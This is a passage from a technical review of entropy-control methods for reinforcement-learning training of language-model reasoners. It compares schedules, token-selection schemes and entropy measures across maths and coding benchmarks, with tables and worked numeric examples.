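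Over long runs, Entrocraft with the straight-line schedule did better than the alternatives at nearly every stage. The table shows accuracy per attempt in per cent:

| Method | AIME 2025 after 100,000 samples | After 200,000 | After 300,000 | After 400,000 | MATH-500 after 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 76.6 |
| Clip-higher | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 78.8 |
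| Clip-Cov | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 77.5 |
| Entrocraft | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 | 79.9 |

GRPO did not improve on AIME 2025 over the last 300,000 samples, while all three methods that preserve entropy kept improving. On MATH-500, Clip-Cov was briefly ahead of Entrocraft, by 79.7% to 79.3% after 300,000 samples, but then its entropy exploded and its score fell.

In shorter runs on 100,000 questions, Entrocraft raised the average over three benchmarks from 47.2% to 53.5% with GRPO, and from 47.4% to 49.8% with GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The paper's summary reports a 50% gain in pass@32 on AIME 2025, but in the benchmark results the score rose from 40.0% to 46.7%, which is two more problems out of 30.

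Larger models gained less. The average score rose from 50.0% to 51.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 54.1% to 55.3% for Qwen3-14B-Base. With Entrocraft, the 4B model outscored the 8B model trained in the same way. This suggests that the 4B result is partly due to luck or to settings tuned on that model. Li and colleagues tested only single-turn maths and only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They expect entropy to be harder to control in multi-turn tasks and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

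### Letting the samples choose the direction

All these schedules assume that high entropy is useful early and low entropy late. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* (ICML 2026) instead makes the useful direction depend on the model's current behaviour. It uses the entropy discrepancy, which measures how far apart the distributions for correct and wrong samples are. This is roughly how much the model's uncertainty differs between problems it tends to solve and problems it tends to get wrong. Raising entropy helps when the discrepancy is large, and lowering entropy helps when it is small.

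In an invented example, a model's entropy averages 0.2 nats on the problems it solves and 0.6 on those it fails. Because this gap is large, the method would encourage variety. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.32, it would encourage confidence. Two models with the same overall average entropy could therefore need opposite treatment.

One plausible explanation follows from the covariance result. A model that is confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong loses entropy fastest under ordinary rewards, so it has the most to gain from a method that counteracts the loss. When confidence and correctness are barely related, entropy falls slowly and there is less collapse to prevent. This would also explain why some teams found that maximising entropy helped and others found that minimising it helped, since their starting models may have differed in how closely confidence tracked correctness.

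The training method monitors the discrepancy and adjusts the entropy coefficient in response. The coefficient can be positive, which gives the usual entropy bonus, or negative, which penalizes entropy. This lets the method push entropy in either direction, unlike Skywork's and AER's controllers. Compared with RL without entropy control, it improved pass@k by 6.7% on AIME 2024 and by 17.52% on puzzles. The reported result against carefully hand-tuned baselines is more modest, with the method matching or beating them. Its main advantage is that nobody has to choose the direction or timing of the switch.

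*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses advantage estimates that sustain entropy in some samples and reduce it in others, instead of pushing entropy in one direction across the whole batch.

### Step counts and measurements

A schedule based on the step count is easy to add to existing software and has no feedback delay. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training models to write database queries, applies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, then removes it. In a run with a small Gemma 4 model, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Without any penalty, it collapsed to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. The schedule improved accuracy by about 2% and let the model keep learning past step 100. Cui and colleagues had found that a KL penalty lowered accuracy, so the penalty may help here because it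 is removed partway. Confirming this would require a run with a constant penalty, which the experiment did not include.

A planned schedule works less well when the model does not behave as expected. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model in *ReToolSQL* began with an entropy of only 0.17, which dropped to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training. The schedule still gave the best result at that size, but *ReToolSQL* partly attributes the smaller gains to there being less entropy to preserve. Chen and colleagues' schedules failed more completely when they were run with uniform changes to the clipping limits, using clip-higher to raise entropy and a looser lower limit to reduce it. The planned rises and falls never appeared, and entropy collapsed.

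A trigger based on measured entropy adapts to such differences. *PAEC* (2026) averages entropy over the first few updates, at positions it selects as important, and sets a lower bound at a fraction of that average. When entropy falls below the bound, a penalty discourages overconfidence and grows as entropy falls further. If entropy stays above the bound, the penalty never acts, whereas a schedule based on the step count intervenes whether or not the model needs it. Averaging over several updates also makes the reference level less noisy than AER's single-batch estimate.

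Oscillatory decay and Entrocraft combine the two approaches by setting thresholds according to progress through the run and corrections according to measured entropy. They can recover from an unexpected fall, but they still depend on the planned length of the run. If an engineer doubles the length of an oscillatory-decay run after it has finished, the entropy ceiling will already have met the floor, so the extra steps will have no room for exploration unless the engineer resets the thresholds.

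Chen and colleagues' scores don't show which approach is better. Oscillatory decay, which uses measurements, scored 1.0 point higher than rise-then-fall, which uses only the step count, on Qwen2.5-7B, but 1.0 point lower on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.5 lower on Phi-4-14B. The two schedules also move entropy along different curves, so the scores don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the curve's shape. A cleaner test would record the clipping limits from a run with feedback and replay them by step count in a second run with different random samples.

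## What can the entropy of single tokens tell a training algorithm?

The schedules in the previous section control the average entropy of each batch, which hides how much entropy varies between tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured token entropy at more than a million positions in responses that Qwen3-8B wrote to AIME problems. It was below 0.01 nats at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at a fifth of them. The high-entropy fifth therefore contributes at least 0.134 nats to the average, while the low-entropy half contributes at most about 0.005. A drop in the average mostly reflects changes at a minority of positions, but it doesn't show at which of them the model became more certain, or whether it now favors good tokens there.

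### Forking tokens

To see what the uncertain positions have in common, Wang and colleagues took the tokens that appeared more than 100 times and ranked them by average entropy. Words that connect or open steps of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "unless", "because", "thus", "suppose" and "assume", ranked near the top. Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions, which the preceding text almost determines, ranked at the bottom. They call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the choice of token there can change the direction of the rest of the response. Entropy is a property of the position, not the word, so "since" may be nearly certain in one sentence and one of many options in another.

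They then set the sampling temperature separately at the forks, the positions with entropy above 0.672 nats. Raising the temperature only at the forks gave much better accuracy than raising it only at the other positions, where the increase could turn the output into nonsense. Lowering it at the forks did more damage than lowering it elsewhere. These results are a fairly direct argument against the ordinary entropy bonus, which also flattens the distribution at the majority of positions, where the model is confident.

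Forks also mostly stay at the same positions during training. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the *DAPO* recipe for 1,360 steps, the 20% of positions with the highest entropy overlapped by 87% with the base model's top 20%.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Their main experiment kept the gradient from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and discarded the rest. The table compares this with training on all tokens, in per cent correct:

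| Base model | Six maths benchmarks, all tokens | Six maths benchmarks, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training the 8B model on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. On the two larger models, keeping only 10% was slightly worse than keeping 20%. Policy entropy was highest with 20%, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the selection works by encouraging exploration. The selection also made responses longer. The 14B model's average grew from about 4,750 to 7,630 tokens, and some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

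Discarding four fifths of the tokens does little harm, which *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) attributes to the size of the gradient. The gradient shrinks along with entropy, as the bound described earlier implies. If the model picks a token with probability 0.999, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits has a length of about 0.0014, compared with 0.37 for the 0.7 token in the running example of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Discarding near-certain tokens therefore hardly changes the update. This explains why performance doesn't drop, but not why the larger models improve.

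A control with randomly chosen tokens weakens the case further. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on all tokens, on the fifth with the highest entropy, and on a random fifth. The averages over four benchmarks were 34.4%, 34.4% and 33.7%, respectively. Since a random fifth does nearly as well, matching full training with the high-entropy fifth is weak evidence that those tokens are special. On AIME alone, the high-entropy fifth scored 1.8%, well below both full training (5.8%) and the random fifth (8.1%). *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports a small gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 44.2% to 44.8%. These results neither contradict nor replicate the large gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

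In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced an advantage for training on high-entropy tokens over training on all tokens or a random selection on AIME 2024. The advantage disappeared on questions about images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO on all tokens averaged 57.1% over seven benchmarks, and GRPO on the top fifth by entropy averaged 56.5%. To find the cause, they added noise to the image and measured how much each next-token distribution changed. The high-entropy fifth missed 41% of the tokens that the noise affected most. A clear picture often leaves little doubt about what to write, so a token can depend heavily on the image and still have low entropy. Selecting tokens by both entropy and dependence on the image raised the average to 58.8%.

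Entropy can also misrank tokens from different responses to the same text question. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so a token at 0.3 nats in a correct response usually produces a larger gradient than one at 0.6 nats in a wrong response. Lv and colleagues therefore multiply entropy by the factor that the advantage and clipping apply to each token's gradient. Choosing the top 20% of tokens by this product scored roughly 1 to 3 points higher on maths benchmarks than choosing them by entropy alone. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) similarly combines entropy with the probability of the token the model picked.

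A fixed entropy threshold of 0.672 nats would select fewer and fewer tokens as the model's entropy fell. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) instead sets the threshold at a percentile within each response, so that it always selects, for example, the tenth of tokens with the highest entropy.

### An entropy term in the advantage

Instead of discarding confident tokens, a training algorithm can give uncertain ones more credit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, found higher entropy at connecting words, in sentences where the model checks its own work, and in sentences unlike anything the base model tends to write. They wanted to encourage such behaviour, so they add a term to each token's advantage:

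$$A'_t=A_t+\min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

For GRPO, $\alpha=0.4$ and $\kappa=2$. The gradient computation treats $H_t$ as a constant, so unlike an entropy bonus, the term doesn't directly push the distribution to be flatter. It only changes how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the sampled token.

The minimum caps the term at half the size of the original advantage. For example, a token in a wrong response might have an advantage of −0.58 at a position with an entropy of 2 nats. Without the cap, the term would be 0.8 and the new advantage +0.22, so training would reward part of a wrong answer. The cap limits the term to 0.29, which makes the new advantage −0.29. Because $\kappa$ is greater than 1, the term is always smaller in size than the advantage and can't reverse its sign. If all responses to a question earn the same reward, both the advantage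 and the term are zero.

The extra credit fades as the model becomes confident. Suppose training reinforces the 0.7 token until the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.23 nats, and the uncapped term from 0.32 to 0.09. Cheng and colleagues also saw the term shrink relative to the original advantage as training progressed. They contrast this with rewarding a model for using reasoning words, which had led it to repeat those words without reasoning.

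The method encourages uncertain choices by making the model more confident in them. After 2,000 steps, policy entropy was 0.17 nats with the term and 0.34 without it. The trained model wrote longer responses, used more connecting words and checked its work more often, and its entropy was lower in those places. Average pass@1 over four maths benchmarks rose by about 1.8 points on both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME 2024 with 256 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, below the 66.7% it had reached before any reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 83.3% to 80.0%.

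The term's effect at a single position helps explain the lower entropy. Unless the cap applies, the term has the same value whichever token the model picks, so its pushes on the policy cancel out when averaged over all possible picks. But a response passes through each position only once, so in practice the term strengthens whichever token the model drew. For a choice between two tokens, the second-order effects described earlier make these random pushes lower entropy on average, as long as the likelier token has a probability below 0.824. Most forks meet this condition. The explanation is only partial because it ignores clipping and shared parameters.

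*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* gives another reason. Updates at high-entropy positions change entropy more, so enlarging their advantages amplifies the current trend, and if entropy is already falling, it falls faster. This happened in the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model's accuracy was still slightly higher with the term than with plain GRPO (45.1% against 44.2%), but Qwen2.5-14B's was lower (41.0% against 42.9%).

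Zhang and colleagues, who developed AER, report less favourable results for the entropy term. On Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO scored 40.7% with the term and 43.9% without it. On Qwen3-8B-Base the scores were almost equal, 46.3% and 46.0%, but pass@32 was 2.4 points lower with the term, a poor result for a method meant to promote exploration. Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. Cheng and colleagues built on a version of GRPO with clip-higher, and without clip-higher the baseline's entropy dropped to 0.03 nats. Because the entropy term speeds up the loss of entropy, it is probably safer when something else, such as clip-higher, keeps entropy up.

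### Current entropy and the change an update causes

A token's entropy describes how undecided the model is at that position now. The change that an update causes there also depends, as shown earlier, on the sampled token's probability and advantage. For a single sampled token, the extended covariance formula from *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* estimates this change as

$$\Delta H_t\approx-\frac{\eta}{L}\,\rho_t A_t\;\pi_t(1-\pi_t)\,(\log\pi_t+H_t)$$

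where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ the number of tokens in the group of responses, $\pi_t$ the probability of the sampled token and $\rho_t$ the ratio of its new to its old probability. The change is zero if clipping has stopped the token. The formula counts only the shift in the sampled token's own logit, so its magnitudes are rough.

Leaving out the common factor $\eta\rho_t/L$, the estimate gives these values:

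| Sampled token | Current entropy | Change if the advantage is +1 | Change if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.7, beside 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.80 nats | −0.093 | +0.093 |
| Probability 0.1, beside 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.80 nats | +0.135 | −0.135 |
| Probability 0.5, one of two equal options | 0.69 nats | 0 | 0 |
| Probability 0.999, beside 0.001 | 0.008 nats | −0.000007 | +0.000007 |

When a position has one common token and one rare one, rewarding the common token lowers entropy and rewarding the rare one raises it, so the position's entropy alone is not enough to predict the direction of change. When two tokens are equally likely, entropy is as high as it can be for two options, yet an update leaves it unchanged to first order. Low entropy is a more reliable guide, because an update at a near-certain position barely changes entropy in either direction.

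STEER, the training method that accompanies this estimate, multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by a weight that shrinks as the estimated change grows:

$$\lambda_t=\exp\left(-c\,\frac{|\Delta H_t|}{\max|\Delta H|}\right)$$

The maximum is over the batch. In the experiments, $c$ is about 0.36, so the token with the largest estimated change gets a weight of 0.7. A token with half that change gets 0.84, and the many tokens with almost no effect keep a weight near 1. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, by contrast, restrain only a small group of tokens.

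STEER dampens increases in entropy as well as decreases because it uses the absolute value. In a stress test that allowed a token's probability to rise sixfold or fall by 99% in one batch, entropy levelled off under STEER after an initial decline but kept falling towards zero under GRPO. This is surprising because STEER has no target entropy and removes at most 30% of any token's contribution, so one would expect it to slow a collapse but not prevent one.

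On six maths benchmarks, STEER raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from GRPO's 44.2% to 48.6%, ahead of Clip-Cov at 45.7%. For Qwen2.5-14B it scored 45.2%, against 42.9%. These figures average two training runs per method. The gains in programming were mostly smaller. On LiveCodeBench, STEER raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from GRPO's 24.4% to 24.9% at 3 billion parameters, from 28.5% to 29.2% at 7 billion, and from 29.3% to 31.8% at 14 billion. On two tests of code editing, the gains were between 1.5 and 2.5 points. GRPO was the only baseline for programming, so these results don't show whether a simpler way of preserving entropy would have done as well.

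### New rollouts from uncertain positions

Local entropy can also guide the collection of new responses, not just the reweighting of existing ones. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from game-playing agents, which return to a promising state before exploring. Its method, FR3E, first samples ordinary responses and drops questions on which all of them succeed or all fail. It then cuts a response at the positions with the highest entropy and has the model write several new continuations from each cut.

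The share of correct continuations from a cut estimates how likely the text up to that point is to lead to a correct answer. If the share rises from a quarter at one cut to three quarters at the next, the passage between them probably helped. Plain GRPO cannot reward that passage separately, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. FR3E measures each continuation against the success rate at its cut, then multiplies the result by $e^{-(V_j-V_{j-1})}$, where $V_j$ is the success rate at cut $j$. In the example the factor is 0.61, which weakens learning where the response is already going well. If the rate had fallen from three quarters to one quarter, the factor would be 1.65.

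Compared with a baseline of GRPO with clip-higher and the same question filter, FR3E raised the average over eight maths benchmarks from 54.3% to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.5% to 65.6% for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 1.8 points on average and nothing on AIME 2024. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two methods used different amounts of computation. Since the baseline did not branch, the comparison also can't show that high entropy is a good criterion for where to branch.

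Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, tested that criterion directly, without any training. They gave several branching rules the same sampling budget and counted how often at least one branch reached a correct answer:

| Where the new branches start | Problems with a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0 |
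| Tokens with the highest entropy | 12.0 |
| Evenly spaced positions | 13.3 |
| Steps that receive the most attention from the model | 14.7 |
| Sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3 |

Branching at the most uncertain tokens did worse than spacing the branches evenly. Yu and colleagues attribute this to uncertain tokens tending to cluster, so that most of the budget goes into resampling one short passage and the rest of the solution goes unexplored. The branches differed most from one another immediately after the split, but that variety did not lead to more correct answers. Branching at the start of the sentences with the highest average entropy spreads the branches out and gave the best result in the test.

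Some high-entropy positions aren't meaningful forks. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", where either choice leads to much the same text. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that failed responses contain a higher density of high-entropy tokens than successful ones, so high entropy may also mean that the model has already gone wrong. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* proposes testing for a fork more directly by swapping in the alternative tokens, letting the model finish the response several times, and seeing whether the outcome changes. This defines a fork better than high entropy does, but it requires many extra rollouts for every position checked.

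## How do outlier tokens and measurement choices distort the signal?

Most controllers respond to the average entropy of a batch, which a few tokens can shift substantially. Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens. The model is nearly certain at 950 positions, with an entropy of 0.02 nats each, and undecided at the other 50, with 1.5 nats each. The average is 0.094 nats. If ten of the near-certain tokens are replaced by garbled text at 8 nats each, equivalent to a choice among about 3,000 equally likely tokens, the average rises to 0.174. A controller with a target of 0.12 nats would switch from raising entropy to lowering it, although 99% of the positions have not changed.

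The table shows the results of applying some common remedies to the same invented data. In the last column, nothing is garbled, but entropy at the 50 undecided positions falls from 1.5 to 0.3 nats, which is a real change that a controller should detect.

| Batch statistic, in nats | Original batch | Ten garbled tokens | Undecided positions sharpen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.094 | 0.174 | 0.034 |
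| Median | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Mean without the highest 1% | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| Mean without the highest 5% | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Mean with each token capped at 2 nats | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Moving average (10% new batch, 90% history) | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.088 |

The median ignores the garbled tokens, but it would also miss a complete collapse at the undecided positions. Dropping the highest 5% of tokens has much the same fault, because the undecided positions are the highest 5%. Dropping 1% works here only because exactly 1% of the tokens are garbled. With twenty garbled tokens, ten would remain after trimming and the reading would be 0.175. A cap fails more gradually, but its level matters. A cap of 3 nats would give 0.124, which is already above the target.

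A moving average can absorb one garbled batch, but if the garbling persists, the average passes 0.12 at the fourth such batch. It also registers only a tenth of any real change at once, which adds delay to controllers that already react late. A gap between two thresholds helps only if it is wider than the jump caused by the garbling. Each statistic also needs its own target. If entropy at the undecided positions rose until the plain mean was 0.12, the mean without the highest 1% of values would be only about 0.10.

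Garbled tokens may be the start of an entropy explosion of the kind that YSS and colleagues recorded, so it may be wrong for a controller to ignore them. In an explosion, lowering entropy is the right response, and a trimmed mean would hide the first signs. An engineer could have the controller use a trimmed or capped mean and separately track the share of tokens with entropy above, say, 5 nats as an alarm.

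### Tokens with an outsized effect on entropy

A token at a high-entropy position inflates the current reading. Other tokens matter because of what happens when the model trains on them, and they need not have high entropy themselves. To find them, Cui and colleagues gave every token in a batch a score based on the covariance theorem:

$$c_i=\bigl(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\bigr)\,\bigl(A_i-\overline{A}\bigr)$$

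The bars mark averages over the batch, and the average of $c_i$ is the batch's covariance. A positive score means that the update should lower entropy. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were very uneven:

| Tokens, ranked by score | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

The overall average is only about 0.003 because large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. The top half of tokens averages 0.152, so the bottom half must average about −0.146. A small group of tokens can therefore change the sign of the overall average. The top 0.2% add 0.006 to it, and without them it would be negative.

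The formula also implies that scores well above 1 must come from rare tokens in wrong responses, where both factors are negative. Jin and colleagues measured a starting entropy of 0.37 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which puts the average log-probability near −0.37. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a common token can be only about 0.37 above the average. The largest advantage in a group of eight responses is 2.65, so a common token in a correct response could score at most about 0.97. The usual explanation, that entropy falls because training rewards what the model already prefers, describes most tokens but not these outliers.

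### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues built two methods on this score. Clip-Cov works as follows:

1. Compute the score of every token in the batch.
2. Collect the tokens that score between 1 and 5.
3. Pick some of these at random, up to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch, or 200 in a million.
4. Set the gradient of the chosen tokens to zero and train on the rest as usual.

The upper bound of 5 exempts many of the most extreme tokens, since the top 0.02% average 5.654. KL-Cov has no such bound and selects the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one. These tokens keep their gradient, but KL-Cov adds a penalty on each, with a weight of 1, for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. The penalty is zero at the first update on a batch because the two policies are identical, so KL-Cov needs more than one update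 per batch to have any effect. The experiments used eight updates per batch.

Both methods kept entropy well above GRPO's, and KL-Cov kept it more than ten times higher after GRPO's had levelled off. KL-Cov's entropy curves were also steadier than the other method's. The scores below are percentages, and the averages cover seven maths benchmarks.

| Method | 7B average | 7B, AIME 2025 | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
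|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 9.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 11.5 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 15.8 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 12.9 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

The printed averages differ slightly from plain means of the seven scores, and the plain means would put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model, 41.7% to 41.1%. Clip-higher alone gave the larger model most of its gain on AIME 2024, so the evidence for selecting tokens by covariance comes more from AIME 2025 and the overall average.

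Other teams' results with Clip-Cov vary widely. It came close to AER, the best method, in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, it averaged 43.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a baseline without it averaged 44.2% and KL-Cov averaged 44.5%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, reports that after earlier attempts at control had failed, Clip-Cov kept an agent's entropy in a band that drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats. It also cautions that this run's settings match the original ones and should not be confused with a later generic default that drops 0.1% of tokens.

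*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that Clip-Cov had the best average of the methods tested at 3 billion parameters but broke down late in training at 7 billion. At step 3,600 it still solved 60.8% of MATH500, but 400 steps later its accuracy was 0.2%, and it never recovered. Responses ran to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. With nearly every response failing, most advantages were zero and few tokens reached a score of 1, so Clip-Cov stopped intervening when the run needed correction.

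The covariance score also grows without limit as a token becomes rarer, but the token's effect on entropy does not. Take two tokens from wrong responses with an advantage of −0.58, in a batch whose average log-probability is −0.2. One has probability 0.001 beside an alternative at 0.999, and the other has probability 0.1 beside alternatives at 0.7 and 0.2. The first scores 3.9 and the second 1.2, but by the first-order formula that YSS and colleagues use, penalizing the second lowers the entropy at its position 23 times as much. This mismatch probably contributes to the near-zero correlation between covariance and actual entropy change that *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov may work partly because they generally shield rare tokens from penalties, much as REPO-R does by design.

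Trimming outliers can hurt training, depending on whether the removed outliers raise or lower entropy. When YSS and colleagues removed both strongly entropy-raising and strongly entropy-lowering updates, training collapsed sooner than with no filter. With Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, it collapsed at about 250 steps instead of roughly 500.

### The long tail of the vocabulary

Entropy can make garbled text look like healthy exploration because a language model's vocabulary is so large. Suppose a model gives 95% of its probability to one sensible token and spreads the other 5% evenly over 150,000 nonsensical ones. The entropy is 0.79 nats, almost the same as for a real choice among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (0.80 nats), but the first model would write nonsense at one position in twenty. An entropy bonus rewards both distributions about equally, and the nonsensical one may be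 easier for a confident model to reach.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* turns this into a bound. For a policy trained to near convergence with entropy coefficient $\beta$, the guarantee on how close it comes to the best reward worsens by

$$\beta\,\log\frac{V^{L}}{N^\star}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size, $L$ the maximum response length and $N^\star$ the number of optimal responses. The fraction compares all possible responses with the optimal ones, so the penalty grows as good responses become rarer. The bound is very loose. With a coefficient of 0.002 and responses of up to 3,072 tokens it can exceed 70, while a correct answer earns a reward of about 1. A simulation with 100,000 possible actions is more informative. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

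The paper's remedy, AEnt, drops the least likely tokens at each position, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and computes the bonus from this clamped entropy. A controller raises the coefficient when clamped entropy is below a chosen range and lowers it when it is above. The coefficient has an upper limit, which protects against the windup described earlier. Six-benchmark averages, calculated from the paper's scores, are as follows in per cent:

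| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with an ordinary fixed bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| GRPO with AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 |

The gains are consistent but small, and each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the test questions themselves. When a fixed coefficient replaced the adaptive one, accuracy stayed about the same, but entropy and response length rose sharply partway through the run. The clamping therefore seems to account for the accuracy gains, while the adaptive coefficient keeps training stable. The clamping's apparent effect is surprising because, read literally, the setting for the first model removes only the least likely third of the vocabulary, leaving about 100,000 tokens at every position.

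SIREN, the method in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, is much more selective. At each position, a top-p mask keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.95$, the nonsensical distribution above shrinks to a single token with zero entropy, while the choice among three tokens keeps its entropy of 0.80 nats. A second mask keeps only the positions with the highest remaining entropy in each response. SIREN also replaces the bonus with a penalty on the squared difference between this masked entropy and its value at the first training step, which pushes entropy back toward that value whether it rises or falls.

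On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN raised average accuracy over five maths benchmarks from 44.2% to 46.1%. Accuracy by majority vote over repeated attempts rose from 48.7% to 54.6%, and the best competing method reached 49.8%. The paper also removes SIREN's parts in turn:

| Version | Majority vote (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| Without the top-p mask | 49.2 | 43.1 |
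| Without the mask on positions | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| Without either mask | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| With both masks but an ordinary bonus | 44.3 | 30.6 |

In the last row, masks alone did not prevent excessive entropy, even with a coefficient of 0.0001. This is probably because the bonus flattens the distribution within the mask, so the mask has to include more tokens to reach $p$, and some of these are worse. The majority-vote scores are also noisy, since removing both masks did less harm than removing either one alone.

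The mask on positions is based on the assumption that the highest-entropy positions are the important ones. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) casts doubt on this for the top 1% of tokens by entropy, which were mostly items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. Words such as "Wait" and "Perhaps" appeared among the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues found such words near the top by entropy, but they averaged over frequent words and selected a fifth of all positions, so both results can be right.

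*Beyond Entropy* (2026) instead changes the measure to second-order Rényi entropy, $-\log\sum_v\pi_v^2$. Squaring makes tiny probabilities negligible, so the nonsensical distribution scores 0.10 and the choice among three tokens scores 0.62. This removes the need for a mask, but a controller would need a new target because the scale is different.

### Different measurements of the same policy

Even without outliers, two teams can measure the same policy and get different numbers. One reason is that entropy can be computed as a full sum over the vocabulary or estimated by averaging $-\log\pi(y_t)$ over the sampled tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that both methods are correct on average when the model being measured also generated the text, but the sampled estimate is noisier. For the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a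 single draw has a standard deviation of 0.70 nats around the true entropy of 0.80. This noise mostly averages out over a million tokens, but it makes readings for single tokens or short responses unreliable.

A worse error arises if software computes the sampled estimate after an update but uses text from the old policy. Suppose training sharpens the three probabilities to 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07. True entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 nats, but the average of $-\log\pi$ over the old samples rises to 0.82. On average, this estimate cannot fall below the old policy's entropy, so it would hide a collapse within the batch. YSS and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the updated policy's full entropy at each position of the old text. Their measurement still misses any change in the text the new policy would write.

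Some systems return only the probabilities of the $K$ most likely tokens. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) computes entropy from these and bounds the contribution of the remaining tokens by assuming that the leftover probability is spread evenly. In the nonsensical example, the top 20 tokens would account for only 0.05 of the 0.79 nats. The paper also uses base-2 logarithms, which make every value 1.44 times as large as in nats, so anyone copying an entropy target between code bases needs to check the unit.

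Measured entropy also depends on how it is averaged. If one response has 100 tokens at 0.1 nats and another has 900 at 0.5, the average is 0.30 when each response counts equally and 0.46 when each token does. Cui and colleagues average by response. The training library verl averages the entropy bonus by token, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) does the same in its baseline. Under token averaging, measured entropy can drift just because uncertain responses get longer.

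Because entropy also depends on temperature, a target set at temperature 1 is meaningless for a reading taken at 0.6.

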